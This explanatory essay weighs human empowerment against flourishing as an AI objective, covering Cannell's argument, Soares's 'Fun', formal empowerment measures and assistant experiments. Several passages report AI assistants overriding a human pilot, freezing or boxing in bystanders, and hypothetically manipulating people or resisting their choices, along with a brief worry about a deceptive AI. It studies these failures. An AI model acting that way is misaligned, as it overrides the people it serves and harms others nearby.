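# Human empowerment and human flourishing as goals for AI: would removing challenge make lives worse?

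## Empowerment, flourishing and the dispute between them

Human empowerment is one proposed objective for advanced AI. It measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens, or how many possible goals the person can reach, whatever they actually want. An AI that aims to maximise this measure is called an empowerment maximiser. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want or would endorse. A central difficulty in the field is that nobody knows how to write down human values, and an AI that has to learn them may learn them wrong. Supporters of the empowerment objective see it as a way to avoid this difficulty. Critics answer that many accounts of a good life include effort and overcoming obstacles, and that an AI that keeps making people more powerful might remove both.

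Suppose an AI can do anything a person attempts, faster and better, and a woman decides to build a wooden sailing boat. Working alone, she would need two years of evenings and end up with a boat that leaks a little. The AI could provide a better one within days. She can still do everything she could before, but she can now also accept the AI's boat and spend those evenings on something else, so her empowerment has increased by any count of reachable outcomes. Whether her life has improved is harder to say. It probably has if she wanted to sail, but if she wanted to have built a boat herself, the AI can't give her that, and its standing offer may even make her evenings of work feel slightly silly.

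Sailing is an end-state goal for her, meaning that only the outcome matters. Having built the boat herself is a process goal, which includes how the outcome came about. If she declines the offer and builds the boat anyway, she takes on optional difficulty, which is difficulty a person accepts even though an easier way to the same outcome is available.

People who play games already have a mild version of this. *High Challenge*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on what would make a long future worth living, imagines a time when people have programs to help them play. A reader replied that players of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, more or less had them already, in the form of tools that look up any item or spell, calculators, and an add-on for trading at the auction house. The reader also had a friend who kept a calendar of his evening raids, which are group missions for up to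 40 players that require strategy and preparation. These players used software for look-ups but still played the raids themselves, though their tools did far less than an AI that could win the raid for them.

### What counts as a good life

Translators usually render the Greek word *eudaimonia* as "flourishing" or "happiness". Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nearly everyone agrees eudaimonia is the highest human good, but that people disagree about what it consists in. He thinks it means living well as a whole, by exercising human capacities excellently. On this account, flourishing is something a person does over a lifetime, not a mood or a possession, which makes it hard for a machine to give to someone.

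Aristotle's answer has several rivals among theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what he or she wants, and many of them count only wants the person would keep after reflection. Life-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well when the person judges that it is going well overall. These are called subjective-welfare views because they all hold that welfare depends on the person's own feelings, desires or judgements.

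Objective-list theorists disagree. They think several things, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Perfectionists, whose view is closest to Aristotle's, think a good life consists of developing and using characteristic human capacities. Achievement has a narrower meaning in this debate than in everyday talk. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines it as a difficult process that competently causes its product. By that definition, the leaky boat, unlike the AI's, is the woman's achievement.

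None of these theories measures how good a life is by how much power a person has. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a person's capability, what she is able to do or be, from her functioning, what she actually does or is. Empowerment is a matter of capability, while the theories above mostly concern functioning, such as the pleasures people feel, the wants that are actually satisfied, and the friendships and skills people have. Anyone who proposes to maximise capability for the sake of functioning therefore needs an argument that greater capability leads to better functioning.

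### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell, who runs a compute-market startup called vast.ai, offered such an argument in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the web forum LessWrong. He begins by observing that more money, health, knowledge, allies and time nearly always help a person, whatever they want in the long run. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. Cannell finds the idea in Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems and, before that, in a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who defined empowerment mathematically as, roughly, how much information an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. Their examples were sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, each of which gives its owner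 more options.

On Cannell's account of human values, evolution selected people for having descendants, but a newborn is decades away from having any. He puts the wait at about a hundred billion cycles of brain activity (a hundred cycles a second for some thirty years), which is too long for any brain to plan over. Evolution instead produced animals that behave as if they were seeking power and options in general, since these lead to descendants in most circumstances. Cannell considers curiosity, the drive for status and even fun to be largely by-products of this. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the love and altruism that tie people to family and allies.

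Cannell assumes that a highly capable AI will learn a model of the world that includes itself and other people. A selfish AI would predict many possible futures, find itself in each one, estimate how much power it has there, and act on the plan that scores highest. To make the AI altruistic, the designer changes only which agent it looks for. The AI then finds the human in each predicted future, estimates how much power the human has there, and chooses its plan on that basis.

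Cannell concludes from this that a safe AI does not need a detailed and accurate model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." In his view, empowerment has the further advantage that power stays useful to people as their values change, whereas a fixed model of someone's values becomes less accurate with every decade.

Cannell's core argument is that at least one of four claims must be true: (1) instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments, (2) approximate empowerment is of no use as a drive for a general AI, (3) such an AI will not learn models of itself and others, or (4) the difference between an altruistic and a selfish AI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises. He considers the second and third unlikely, and says the first would be good news, because an AI with no general reason to seek power is less dangerous. One reader commented on the essay that all four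 could be false and that Cannell had given no argument to the contrary. The reader seems right. Somebody could grant that power is useful and that AI systems will model people, and still doubt that changing whose empowerment the AI maximises is a small change. The system has to identify the right human in its predictions and keep track of her as she changes, and Cannell himself wrote in a reply that this seems to be much of the challenge.

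In the discussion below the essay he also states the link between power and values more exactly. Let *w*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, let *V*(*w*ₜ) be how good that state is by the person's own values, and let *P*(*w*ₜ) be how much power she has in it. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a planner puts on each moment relative to the moment before, so that a β close to 1 means great patience. And let *f* be the planner, which takes a quantity to maximise and returns a course of events. Cannell's claim is that

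*f*( Σ βᵗ *P*(*w*ₜ) ) ≈ *f*( Σ βᵗ *V*(*w*ₜ) ) as β approaches 1.

This means that if the planner is patient enough, the plan that gives the person the most power is nearly the same as the plan that best serves her values. He asserts this for a wide class of values, without proof. He accepts that it fails for someone who wants to die, and that it covers only the long-term part of what people care about, which is why the title includes "almost". In the short term, people may prefer an expensive dinner to the options the money would buy, so he would have the AI learn their short-term values.

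*V* scores the world as it stands at a moment. "There is a sound boat at the jetty" fits this easily, but "She built it" fits only if the description of each moment includes the history behind it. Even then, *P* would not reflect whether she built the boat, because *P* depends on what she can do from now on, and she can sail the boat either way. The skill she gained by building it would count, but only for its later uses. In one reply, Cannell does let value depend on the whole course of events, which would leave room for process goals. But when he restates the convergence claim a line later, he returns to a sum over moments.

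### The November 2022 exchange

The objection that gives this dispute its name came up almost in passing in a LessWrong thread in November 2022. Cannell argued there that an agent that properly accounts for its uncertainty about what is valuable will put increasing weight on keeping options open, and that the same reasoning applied to human values leads to an AI that empowers people. Another participant partly agreed but raised two worries. The first was that people are not rational, so an AI might empower them to make mistakes. The second was that empowerment taken too far runs into "problems with Eudaimonia", since people probably would not want an AI to remove all challenge.

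In reply, Cannell mostly accepted that an AI which hands power to people could lead to a worse future than an ideal AI ruler would, if people use that power badly. This did not worry him much, partly because he thought empowering people would probably include helping them foresee consequences. He thought the ideal AI would help people upload their minds to computers and then give up control. He did not respond to the remark about challenge.

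In a long exchange about safety, Cannell faced the objection that people accept many restrictions for good reasons, such as a fence at the top of the stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and sockets that hide live wires. Cannell answered that these restrictions trade one kind of power for another. Death, disability and addiction take away nearly all of a person's options, so a fence that prevents a fall leaves a child with more power over a lifetime. Cannell added that the AI should calculate this from its own understanding of the world rather than the child's.

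That answer has implications for challenge, although nobody in the thread discussed them. An AI that goes by its own long-run estimate may leave a struggle in place, or even set one up, if the struggle builds an ability the person will need. It could let a child fall off a bicycle a few times so that the child learns to ride. But it would have much less reason to do so if it could itself provide whatever the ability was for.

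Only one person replied directly to the point about eudaimonia. They did not usually see it as a problem, because their values had "different atomic building blocks", and they were more worried that training might produce an AI with some other objective and a reason to deceive people about it. This reply only describes one person's values, so it gives people who value challenge no reason to stop valuing it.

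A sympathetic commenter on Cannell's essay also worried about removing challenge. The commenter shared Cannell's hopes for the far future and considered empowerment an end in itself as well as a means, but found power far sweeter when a person has won it than when it is given. In a video game, the commenter wrote, scraping through under an absurd handicap feels better than walking through everything with a free power-up that makes the player invincible. The commenter argued that individuals must always have something to strive for, or there is not much difference left between life and death, but did not know how widely other people share this feeling.

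### Soares's post and Cannell's comment

Nate Soares took up the same worry in April 2023 in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* He is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of very capable AI. When he tells people that friendly superintelligent machines would make most of the world's problems easier to fix, some object that a life without problems would be terrible. Soares fully agrees, and thinks an AI that aggressively solved everyone's problems and gave everyone whatever they asked for could destroy all the value in the future.

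Soares guesses that a good future would leave people with real decisions that have real consequences, obstacles they must overcome, and the chance to fail. It would also end senseless death, misfortunes that strike good people for no reason, and horrific, irreversible penalties for a moment's inattention. He calls this goal "Fun" and does not claim to know exactly what it consists of, so he does not want anyone to give an AI a list of philosophers' current best guesses about the good. He hopes that people will eventually build machines that can look at what humans care about and come to care about it too. He regards this as a distant goal, and thinks the first powerful AI systems should do some minimal task that ends the period of acute danger, leaving Fun for later.

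Cannell commented on the post in one sentence: "This is AGI optimizing for human empowerment." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people in every area.) Someone replied that empowerment was probably part of it but came nowhere near closing the important gaps, and the discussion then turned to technical questions about how AI systems might cooperate or fail.

Cannell had good reason to recognise his own proposal in what Soares wants. A person whose decisions have real consequences is, nearly by definition, empowered, and someone who can fail has more outcomes open to her than someone who cannot. Soares's wish to end disproportionate and irreversible penalties also matches what Cannell had said about the fence on the stairs. The two describe nearly the same ideal but disagree about whether empowerment captures it. Of the things Soares wants, obstacles fit empowerment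 worst. An obstacle seems to reduce what a person can bring about, so an AI that maximises empowerment has a reason to remove it unless it will increase what she can do later. Soares wants some obstacles to stay, and he gives no sign that he wants them only as training.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

The objection from eudaimonia sounds like one claim, but someone who presses it is relying on answers to three separate questions:

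1. Does maximising empowerment remove difficulty?
2. Is difficulty good for people?
3. Is it enough that people may choose it?

The objection has full force only if the answers are yes, yes and no. The commenter of November 2022 assumed the first two answers, and the participant with different building blocks rejected the second. Soares accepts the second, but his post does not discuss empowerment.

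Whether maximising empowerment removes difficulty depends on what that objective would lead an AI to do. Researchers can answer this without a theory of the good life, and in small simulated worlds they can run the objective and observe what the AI does. The answer may well depend on how the designer measures power, how far ahead the AI plans, and whether the measure counts what the woman can do by herself or what she can get done by asking.

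Whether difficulty is good for people is a question about well-being, and it helps to distinguish between difficulty being useful and being valuable in itself. Nearly everyone agrees that difficulty is often useful, because it teaches people and makes them more resilient. It is harder to say whether difficulty is good when it teaches nothing the person will ever need. A hedonist can see value in such difficulty only if it is pleasant or leads to pleasure. A perfectionist may see value in it anyway, because hard things exercise abilities that easy things don't.

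Even someone who is sure that difficulty is good faces the question about choice. The woman in the example can still build by hand, because a larger set of options normally contains the old ones. A defender of empowerment can therefore say that anyone who values difficulty is free to have it. Soares's wording is a little stronger than this defence allows, since he speaks of obstacles that people *must* overcome.

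A commenter on Soares's post distinguished problems people tackle for the sake of the solution from those they tackle for the sake of the problem. If a button could eliminate cancer for good, the commenter wrote, no sane person would refuse to press it, even though many medical researchers are probably motivated by taking part in the search. The commenter suspected that the two kinds of problem are not independent, which complicates any plan to have AI solve the first kind quickly and leave the second for people to enjoy. The commenter's reason was that a theoretical problem is more absorbing, and more rewarding in the end, when the fate of a civilisation depends on it than when it is a trivial puzzle. The commenter suggested that fully immersive simulations of the search for a cure could perhaps stand in for the real search.

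## How an AI can be made to maximise human empowerment

What an empowerment maximiser does to difficulty depends on the exact quantity it maximises, and researchers have proposed several. All of them go back to the channel capacity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put forward in 2005. In the notation of Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, slightly simplified, a person's empowerment in a state *s* is

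*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), with the maximum over all ways of acting *p*(*A* | *s*).

*A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S*′ is the state of the world *n* steps later, and a way of acting is a probability for each possible sequence. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits an onlooker learns about the later state by learning which actions the person took. It equals *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*), the onlooker's uncertainty about the later state before learning the actions minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The formula uses the way of acting that makes *I* largest, even if the person would never act like that, so an AI can calculate this maximum without knowing what she wants.

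Suppose a woman is in a room with four floor cells, any of which she can reach within the *n* steps. Her actions fully determine where she ends up, so the second term is zero. If she picks each cell equally often, the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now an AI opens a door so that she can reach 16 cells. Her empowerment rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so an empowerment maximiser opens the door whether or not she wants to leave the room. Each doubling of the number of cells she can reach adds one bit, so going from 4 cells to 8 adds as much as going from 400 to 800.

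Chance lowers her empowerment. Suppose the door is shut, the four cells form a ring, and the floor is so slippery that she is equally likely to land in the cell she aimed for or the next one clockwise. She can still reach every cell, but someone who knows her action has one bit of uncertainty about where she will land, so her empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. Drying the floor would add one bit, as would doubling the number of cells in a room where she never slipped.

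Two details of the formula caused problems early on. The 2005 version measured the information that reaches the agent's own senses, and Cannell points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a mirror, or a program that echoes whatever someone types, scores very well by that measure. Later researchers therefore mostly measure the agent's influence on the state of the world instead. Channel capacity also includes action sequences that the person could never find. For example, some string of characters, typed today, would give her control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the naive formula gives her about the same score as if the money were already in her bank account. Cannell thinks the calculation should probably cover only actions that a realistic model of the person could produce.

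To use the formula, an AI predicts how much empowerment the person would have after each action it could take, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. It can rarely calculate this exactly. With five moves available at each step, there are almost ten million sequences of ten steps. Most of the later work has been on finding something easier to compute.

### Early approximations

In a world without chance, the formula reduces to counting the states a person can reach. Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques used this in 2021 to train assistants that knew nothing about the goals of the agent they were helping. Cannell's essay describes their tests. In a small grid world, the assistant opened a door for the agent. If it planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so that the agent could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far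 ahead, it blocked the tunnel to stop the agent from entering an area with few options. In a game of tag, assistants trained to increase the agent's choices protected it from its pursuers better than assistants trained with direct supervision.

A year earlier, Yuqing Du and colleagues had tried a different approximation in *Assistance via Empowerment*. Their program simulates many futures in which the person acts at random and measures how widely the final states spread. The assistant receives a reward for increasing this variance. In one test, a computer game in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft on the moon, the researchers trained a copilot on a mixture of the game's reward and the empowerment reward. At some weights, the copilot helped people land, usually by steadying the craft. When the empowerment reward had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a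 craft in the air can still reach more places than one that has landed.

A commenter on Cannell's essay took this as evidence that empowerment is unsafe to maximise. Cannell replied that the result depended on the game's settings, and that the game is too short for empowerment and people's goals to converge. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash meant death, and the crew had years of work to do on the ground, the plan that kept the most options open would end in a safe landing. The commenter answered that choosing the horizon is hard, since an AI with a short one hovers and an AI with a very long one never lets anybody spend money. Cannell is right about the longer mission, but his answer depends on there being more to do after the landing than before it. Some things people want to do, such as retiring, permanently reduce their options.

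Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour. They call the result effective empowerment:

*E* = expected value of Σ γᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the person's action at time *t*, *s*⁺ is the state at some random later time, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later moments count. This is easier to estimate, because the assistant needs only to watch what happens. It also changes what the word means. A person who always does the same thing in a given situation has an effective empowerment of zero there, however many other things she could do.

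The assistant estimates this quantity by learning three sets of numbers from experience. The first summarises the current situation and the human's action, the second the situation without the action, and the third a later state. Training makes each of the first two match the third when that later state actually followed. The assistant's reward is how much more closely the first matches the third than the second does, so it is large when the human's action strongly affects what happens next.

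The researchers tested this on a grid where a simulated human walks to a goal and the assistant can shift blocks. With two blocks, their method and Du's ended up about equal. With more blocks their method did much better, and Du's did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also used Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, in which a program that imitated recorded human play took the human's part. The average rewards in three kitchens were:

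| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the human's reward | Du's method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the human to put an onion in a pot, and then to add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

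They also proved that if the planner looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most (*b*/e) × *J*. Here *J* is the person's average reward over all the reward functions she might have, *b* measures how reliably she picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees that *J* is not too low. This is weaker than Cannell's claim that the most empowering plan is nearly the best plan for the person. The proof also assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, but nobody wants most of the possible arrangements of her kitchen furniture, for example. It further assumes that every state remains reachable, which isn't true for people either.

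### A coding assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer

Programs that suggest code as a programmer types often suggest too much. The programmer accepts a long block, then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what she wanted. Ellis and colleagues used empowerment to teach a large language model (a program trained to predict text) when to stop.

They start from finished programs and cut each one at a random point, treating everything before the cut as what the programmer has written so far. A language model that sees only this text, without the task, estimates how probable the actual continuation is. The researchers then find the longest stretch of the continuation for which

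−log₂ (probability of the stretch, given the text so far) < η,

where η is a threshold they choose. They train the assistant to write that stretch and no more. With η = 0.32, the stretch ends before its total probability drops to about 80 per cent, and with η = 4 it ends before the probability drops to 1 in 16.

The connection with empowerment comes from an inequality. The mutual information between the next piece of text a person writes and the text that comes later can't exceed the uncertainty about that next piece. If anyone could have predicted what she would type, typing it gives her almost no influence over the finished program. The assistant writes this predictable text for her and stops where the program could go several ways. Unpredictable text may have little influence too, as with the exact wording of a comment, so the assistant will also leave people some choices that don't matter.

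In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it alone and then up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the empowerment assistant with η = 4. The other was the same language model without the empowerment training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (word fragments).

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
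|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). For enjoyment, Ellis and colleagues report *p* = 0.015, which matches a one-sided test for 14 people out of 18; a two-sided test gives about 0.03. The preference is probably real, but its cause is less clear. The empowerment assistant interrupted less and wrote less each time, and people might have liked any quieter assistant as much. They had also worked on the problem alone first, so they probably knew roughly what they wanted to write.

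In the larger, simulated tests, a language model called Gemma-3-27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding up to ten tokens of its own. When the assistant was the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the pair solved 17.6 per cent of the problems after empowerment training and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative. With a stronger simulated programmer, Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 28.2 and 17.0 per cent. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192 per cent over a baseline trained on human text, but this figure matches only one comparison in the paper's tables, 28.2 against 9.7 per cent. Against the best alternative in that same test, the gain is 66 per cent. "Human text" is also a loose description, because Gemma or Llama wrote the 4,138 training programs.

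Ellis and colleagues add a score that rewards a correct program and subtracts points for the text the person had to read and write to get it. Each token she writes lowers the score five times as much as each token she reads. This is sensible for programmers who want to finish, but it counts her own work only against the score.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Channel capacity counts outcomes that an onlooker could tell apart, whether or not the person could aim at any of them. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, wanted a measure closer to Sen's idea of capability. They published a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), then derived much of the measure's form from explicit axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

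A goal, for them, is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wanted. These are end-state goals, unless the description of a state includes how it came about. For each goal *g*, the person's goal-attainment capability *C* is

- 1, if the goal already holds;
- 0, if it doesn't hold and nothing more can happen;
- γ × the expected value of *C* at the next step, in every other case.

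The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the expected value assumes that the person acts as someone with goal *g* would. *C* is therefore the probability that she reaches the goal if she pursues it, reduced for each step she takes to get there. The AI doesn't guess which goal she has, but it needs a model of how she would behave under each of many goals, which still requires knowing a lot about her.

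Her individual power adds up these capabilities:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham think ζ = 2 is a natural choice. If she can reach any of 16 goals immediately and with certainty, *I* is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the same as in the room with the open door. If each goal takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, every *C* is about 0.90 and her power drops to 3.7 bits. An AI can therefore raise the measure by shortening the way to a goal, even without adding new ones. The exponent gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different results gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

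In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive this formula in stages. If the labels of the goals don't matter and each goal counts independently of the others, power must be some function of a sum over the goals. A preference for reliability means that a high *C* must count more than proportionally. If a uniform delay should never change which of two situations gives more power, *C* must be raised to an exponent, as in *C*². The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two unconnected parts of her life add up. The formula for *C* itself has less justification, because the axioms allow several options and they say they chose the simplest.

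They also model people as imperfectly rational. In the 2025 version, a person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and she expects the AI to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. The two researchers know that few people think like this. They assume it because it gives the AI a reason to make promises and label its buttons properly, since a person who knows what the AI will do can reach more of her goals. The AI also gains by creating situations in which people think more clearly.

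An AI that affects many people needs a rule for combining their power. Simply adding up everyone's bits would let it take power from the weak whenever the strong gained more. Heitzig and Potham instead use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), with the sum over all people.

The number ξ sets how much the worst-off count, and the earlier paper recommends a value of at least 1. If ξ = 1 and two people have 3 bits of power each, *P* is 2. If the AI moves 2 bits from one to the other, leaving them with 5 and 1, *P* falls to 0.91. While the weaker person has only 1 bit, *P* stays below 1 however powerful the other becomes. The rule is meant to protect a person's last bit of power and to give an all-powerful person no weight.

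Time raises the same problem, since an AI could leave people helpless for years on the promise of great power later. The long-term objective is

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γʳ 2^(−η*P*))^ρ],

where the sum runs over the present and all later moments, *r* is the number of steps until each moment, E is the average over what might happen, and η and ρ are further settings (this η has nothing to do with the coding assistant's threshold). Leaving discounting aside, two moments with *P* = 2 score higher than one with *P* = 4 followed by one with *P* = 0. An AI with this objective could still make a child struggle now for the sake of later ability, but it would need a larger gain to justify each further loss. It also maximises *L* only softly, choosing better actions more often without always insisting on the best, because Heitzig and Potham worry about what happens when an AI pushes an imperfect measure to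 its limit.

The case so far is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper argues from small, simplified situations that an AI maximising human empowerment would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. It leaves tests at scale to a companion paper.

### Where the measures go wrong

A commenter on Cannell's essay asked what would happen if the AI forced a person to stand in front of a box that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different world, so channel capacity is enormous. But she doesn't know which action leads to which world, so she is unlikely to get a future she would choose. Effective empowerment has the same flaw. If she presses one of 1,024 buttons at random and each produces a different world, she scores 10 bits.

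Goal-attainment capability can give the box a low score, if the AI models the person correctly. If she can't read the cipher, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching any particular one of the 1,024 worlds. With ζ = 2, all these goals together add about a thousandth to the sum, while one goal she was certain to reach would add 1. But if the AI models her as always finding the best action, as though she could read the cipher, the box scores as highly as before. So the protection depends on an accurate model of what people can work out, which is part of what the empowerment proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

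The commenter's second point was that people often prefer to have less power, and a better model doesn't solve this problem. Someone may want others to have a say, fear being corrupted by power, or want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typing error. Cannell's answer about the fence on the stairs also applies to the typing error, but not to the person who wants to share power.

Another commenter imagined someone who has spent 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decides she wants to die. Her death would reduce her empowerment to zero. Cannell agreed that an AI that aimed only to empower her would never want her to give up, but he thought one that aimed to empower all of humanity might accept some such deaths. In a later reply he argued that opposing suicide counts in favour of the objective. He gave the example of Bob, a happy man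 who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray damages his brain. Before the damage, Bob would have wanted somebody to prevent this, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell said that most people who want to die want their suffering to end, and would take an option that ended it without killing them.

That is a good reason for an AI to offer help first, and it may be true of most people who are suicidal. It does not apply to the woman in the example, who is neither ill nor deceived. A third commenter noted that several countries permit euthanasia and said it was sometimes the moral choice. The woman's defender added that if she must negotiate with the AI or overpower it to get something she might validly want, its designers still need an AI that lets people correct it.

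Less final choices also lower the score, because people use up options to get something. One commenter mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. The goal-based measure does no better, because it counts "they have a child" as one more goal within the couple's reach. The AI therefore has a reason to keep that possibility open, but also to discourage them from acting on it if parenthood would put many other goals out of reach.

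Charlie Steiner, who also commented on the essay, went further. He wrote that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would prefer to persuade or rewrite him until he wanted power for its own sake, and would do the same to a sadist. Cannell replied that the AI would have no reason to change anyone's long-term goals, and that a very capable AI could make a person rich faster by working than by brainwashing him, but he conceded that it might want to make people more patient. The worry seems stronger than he allows if the AI maximises effective empowerment, because that measure depends on how people actually behave, so changing their habits changes the score.

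These cases all concern the person the AI is trying to help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how that help affects someone else in the same place. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. After training, the researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with what it would have been alongside an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment with the trained assistant. Each row covers 100 layouts.

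| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others left a bystander shut in a corner because the user had nothing to gain from that corner. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment maximiser had less reason to do this, since it already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's future.

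Yang and colleagues also prove that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. This is nearly true by definition, so the experiments matter more to the argument. They use tiny worlds, and their baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random rather than no assistant. Still, the empowerment maximiser did less harm than the goal-inferring assistant in every row, although the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance.

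To remedy this, the researchers trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original empowerment maximiser had harmed the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The sum weights both people equally, but other weightings are possible, and Yang and colleagues see no ground truth about whom to put first. Heitzig and Potham's *P* settles the question by favouring whoever has least power, but the AI then has to know what every bystander is able to do, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

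## What an empowerment maximiser does to difficulty

The formula for individual power is short enough to apply by hand to a difficult task. Take a climber who is at home and who gets to the top of her local mountain three times in ten when she tries. She is an invented illustration and doesn't appear in any of the papers; only the formula comes from Heitzig and Potham. With ζ = 2, it is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²,

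where *C* is her goal-attainment capability for each goal. To begin with, ignore delay, so that each *C* is simply the probability that she reaches the goal if she pursues it.

### The climber and the lift

Suppose the AI counts only two end-state goals, being at home and being at the summit. She is already at home, so her capability *C* for that goal is 1. Her capability for the summit is 0.3. Her power is log₂(1² + 0.3²) = log₂ 1.09, or about 0.12 bits. If the AI builds a lift to the summit that always works, both capabilities are 1 and her power rises to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

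If the AI instead trained her to succeed nine times in ten without a lift, she would have only log₂ (1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits of power, less than the 1 bit she has with the lift. Once the lift exists, training adds nothing to her power, because her capability for the summit is already 1, the maximum. The lift also keeps her power at 1 bit if she forgets how to climb.

Channel capacity, the older measure, is also higher with the lift. If a failed attempt just leaves her back at home, it is 0.18 bits unaided and 1 bit with the lift.

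The result changes if the AI counts process goals. Replace "summit" with two goals, "climbed to the summit" and "carried to the summit":

| Situation | *C* for "climbed" | *C* for "carried" | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lift | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 bits |
| No lift, after training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.86 bits |
| Lift | 0.3 | 1 | 1.06 bits |
| Lift, after her skill decays | 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 bits |
| Lift, after training | 0.9 | 1 | 1.49 bits |

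The AI still builds the lift, but it now also has a reason to train her. It has only a weak reason to stop her skill from decaying, because squaring makes small probabilities count for very little. Channel capacity again gives similar figures, 1.09 bits with the lift and 1.43 after training. So the choice between the two formulas matters much less here than whether "climbed" and "carried" count as different outcomes.

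An empowerment maximiser wouldn't stop at training her to 0.9, because her power would be highest, at log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, if she never failed. The climb might still be tiring, but the outcome wouldn't be in doubt. Nate Soares wants people in a good future to keep the chance to fail, but under this formula that chance lowers her power. Making her infallible doesn't take any goals away from her, because she can still turn back on purpose.

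The result also depends a good deal on how finely the designer divides up the goals. If ten routes up the mountain count as ten separate goals, training that takes her from 0.3 to 0.9 on all of them adds 1.8 bits. If the designer counts one way to climb and ten kinds of lift, the same training adds 0.09 bits.

Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that some goals may come in many more variations than others, which would distort the measure. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal or, where several histories can lead to the same state, every possible continuation of events from the present. Climbing up and riding up would then count separately without anyone having to list them. But if the AI's model of the world includes jackets, so would climbing in a red jacket and climbing in a blue one, and nothing in the count would make the difference between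 climbing and riding more important than the difference in jacket colour.

### Delay

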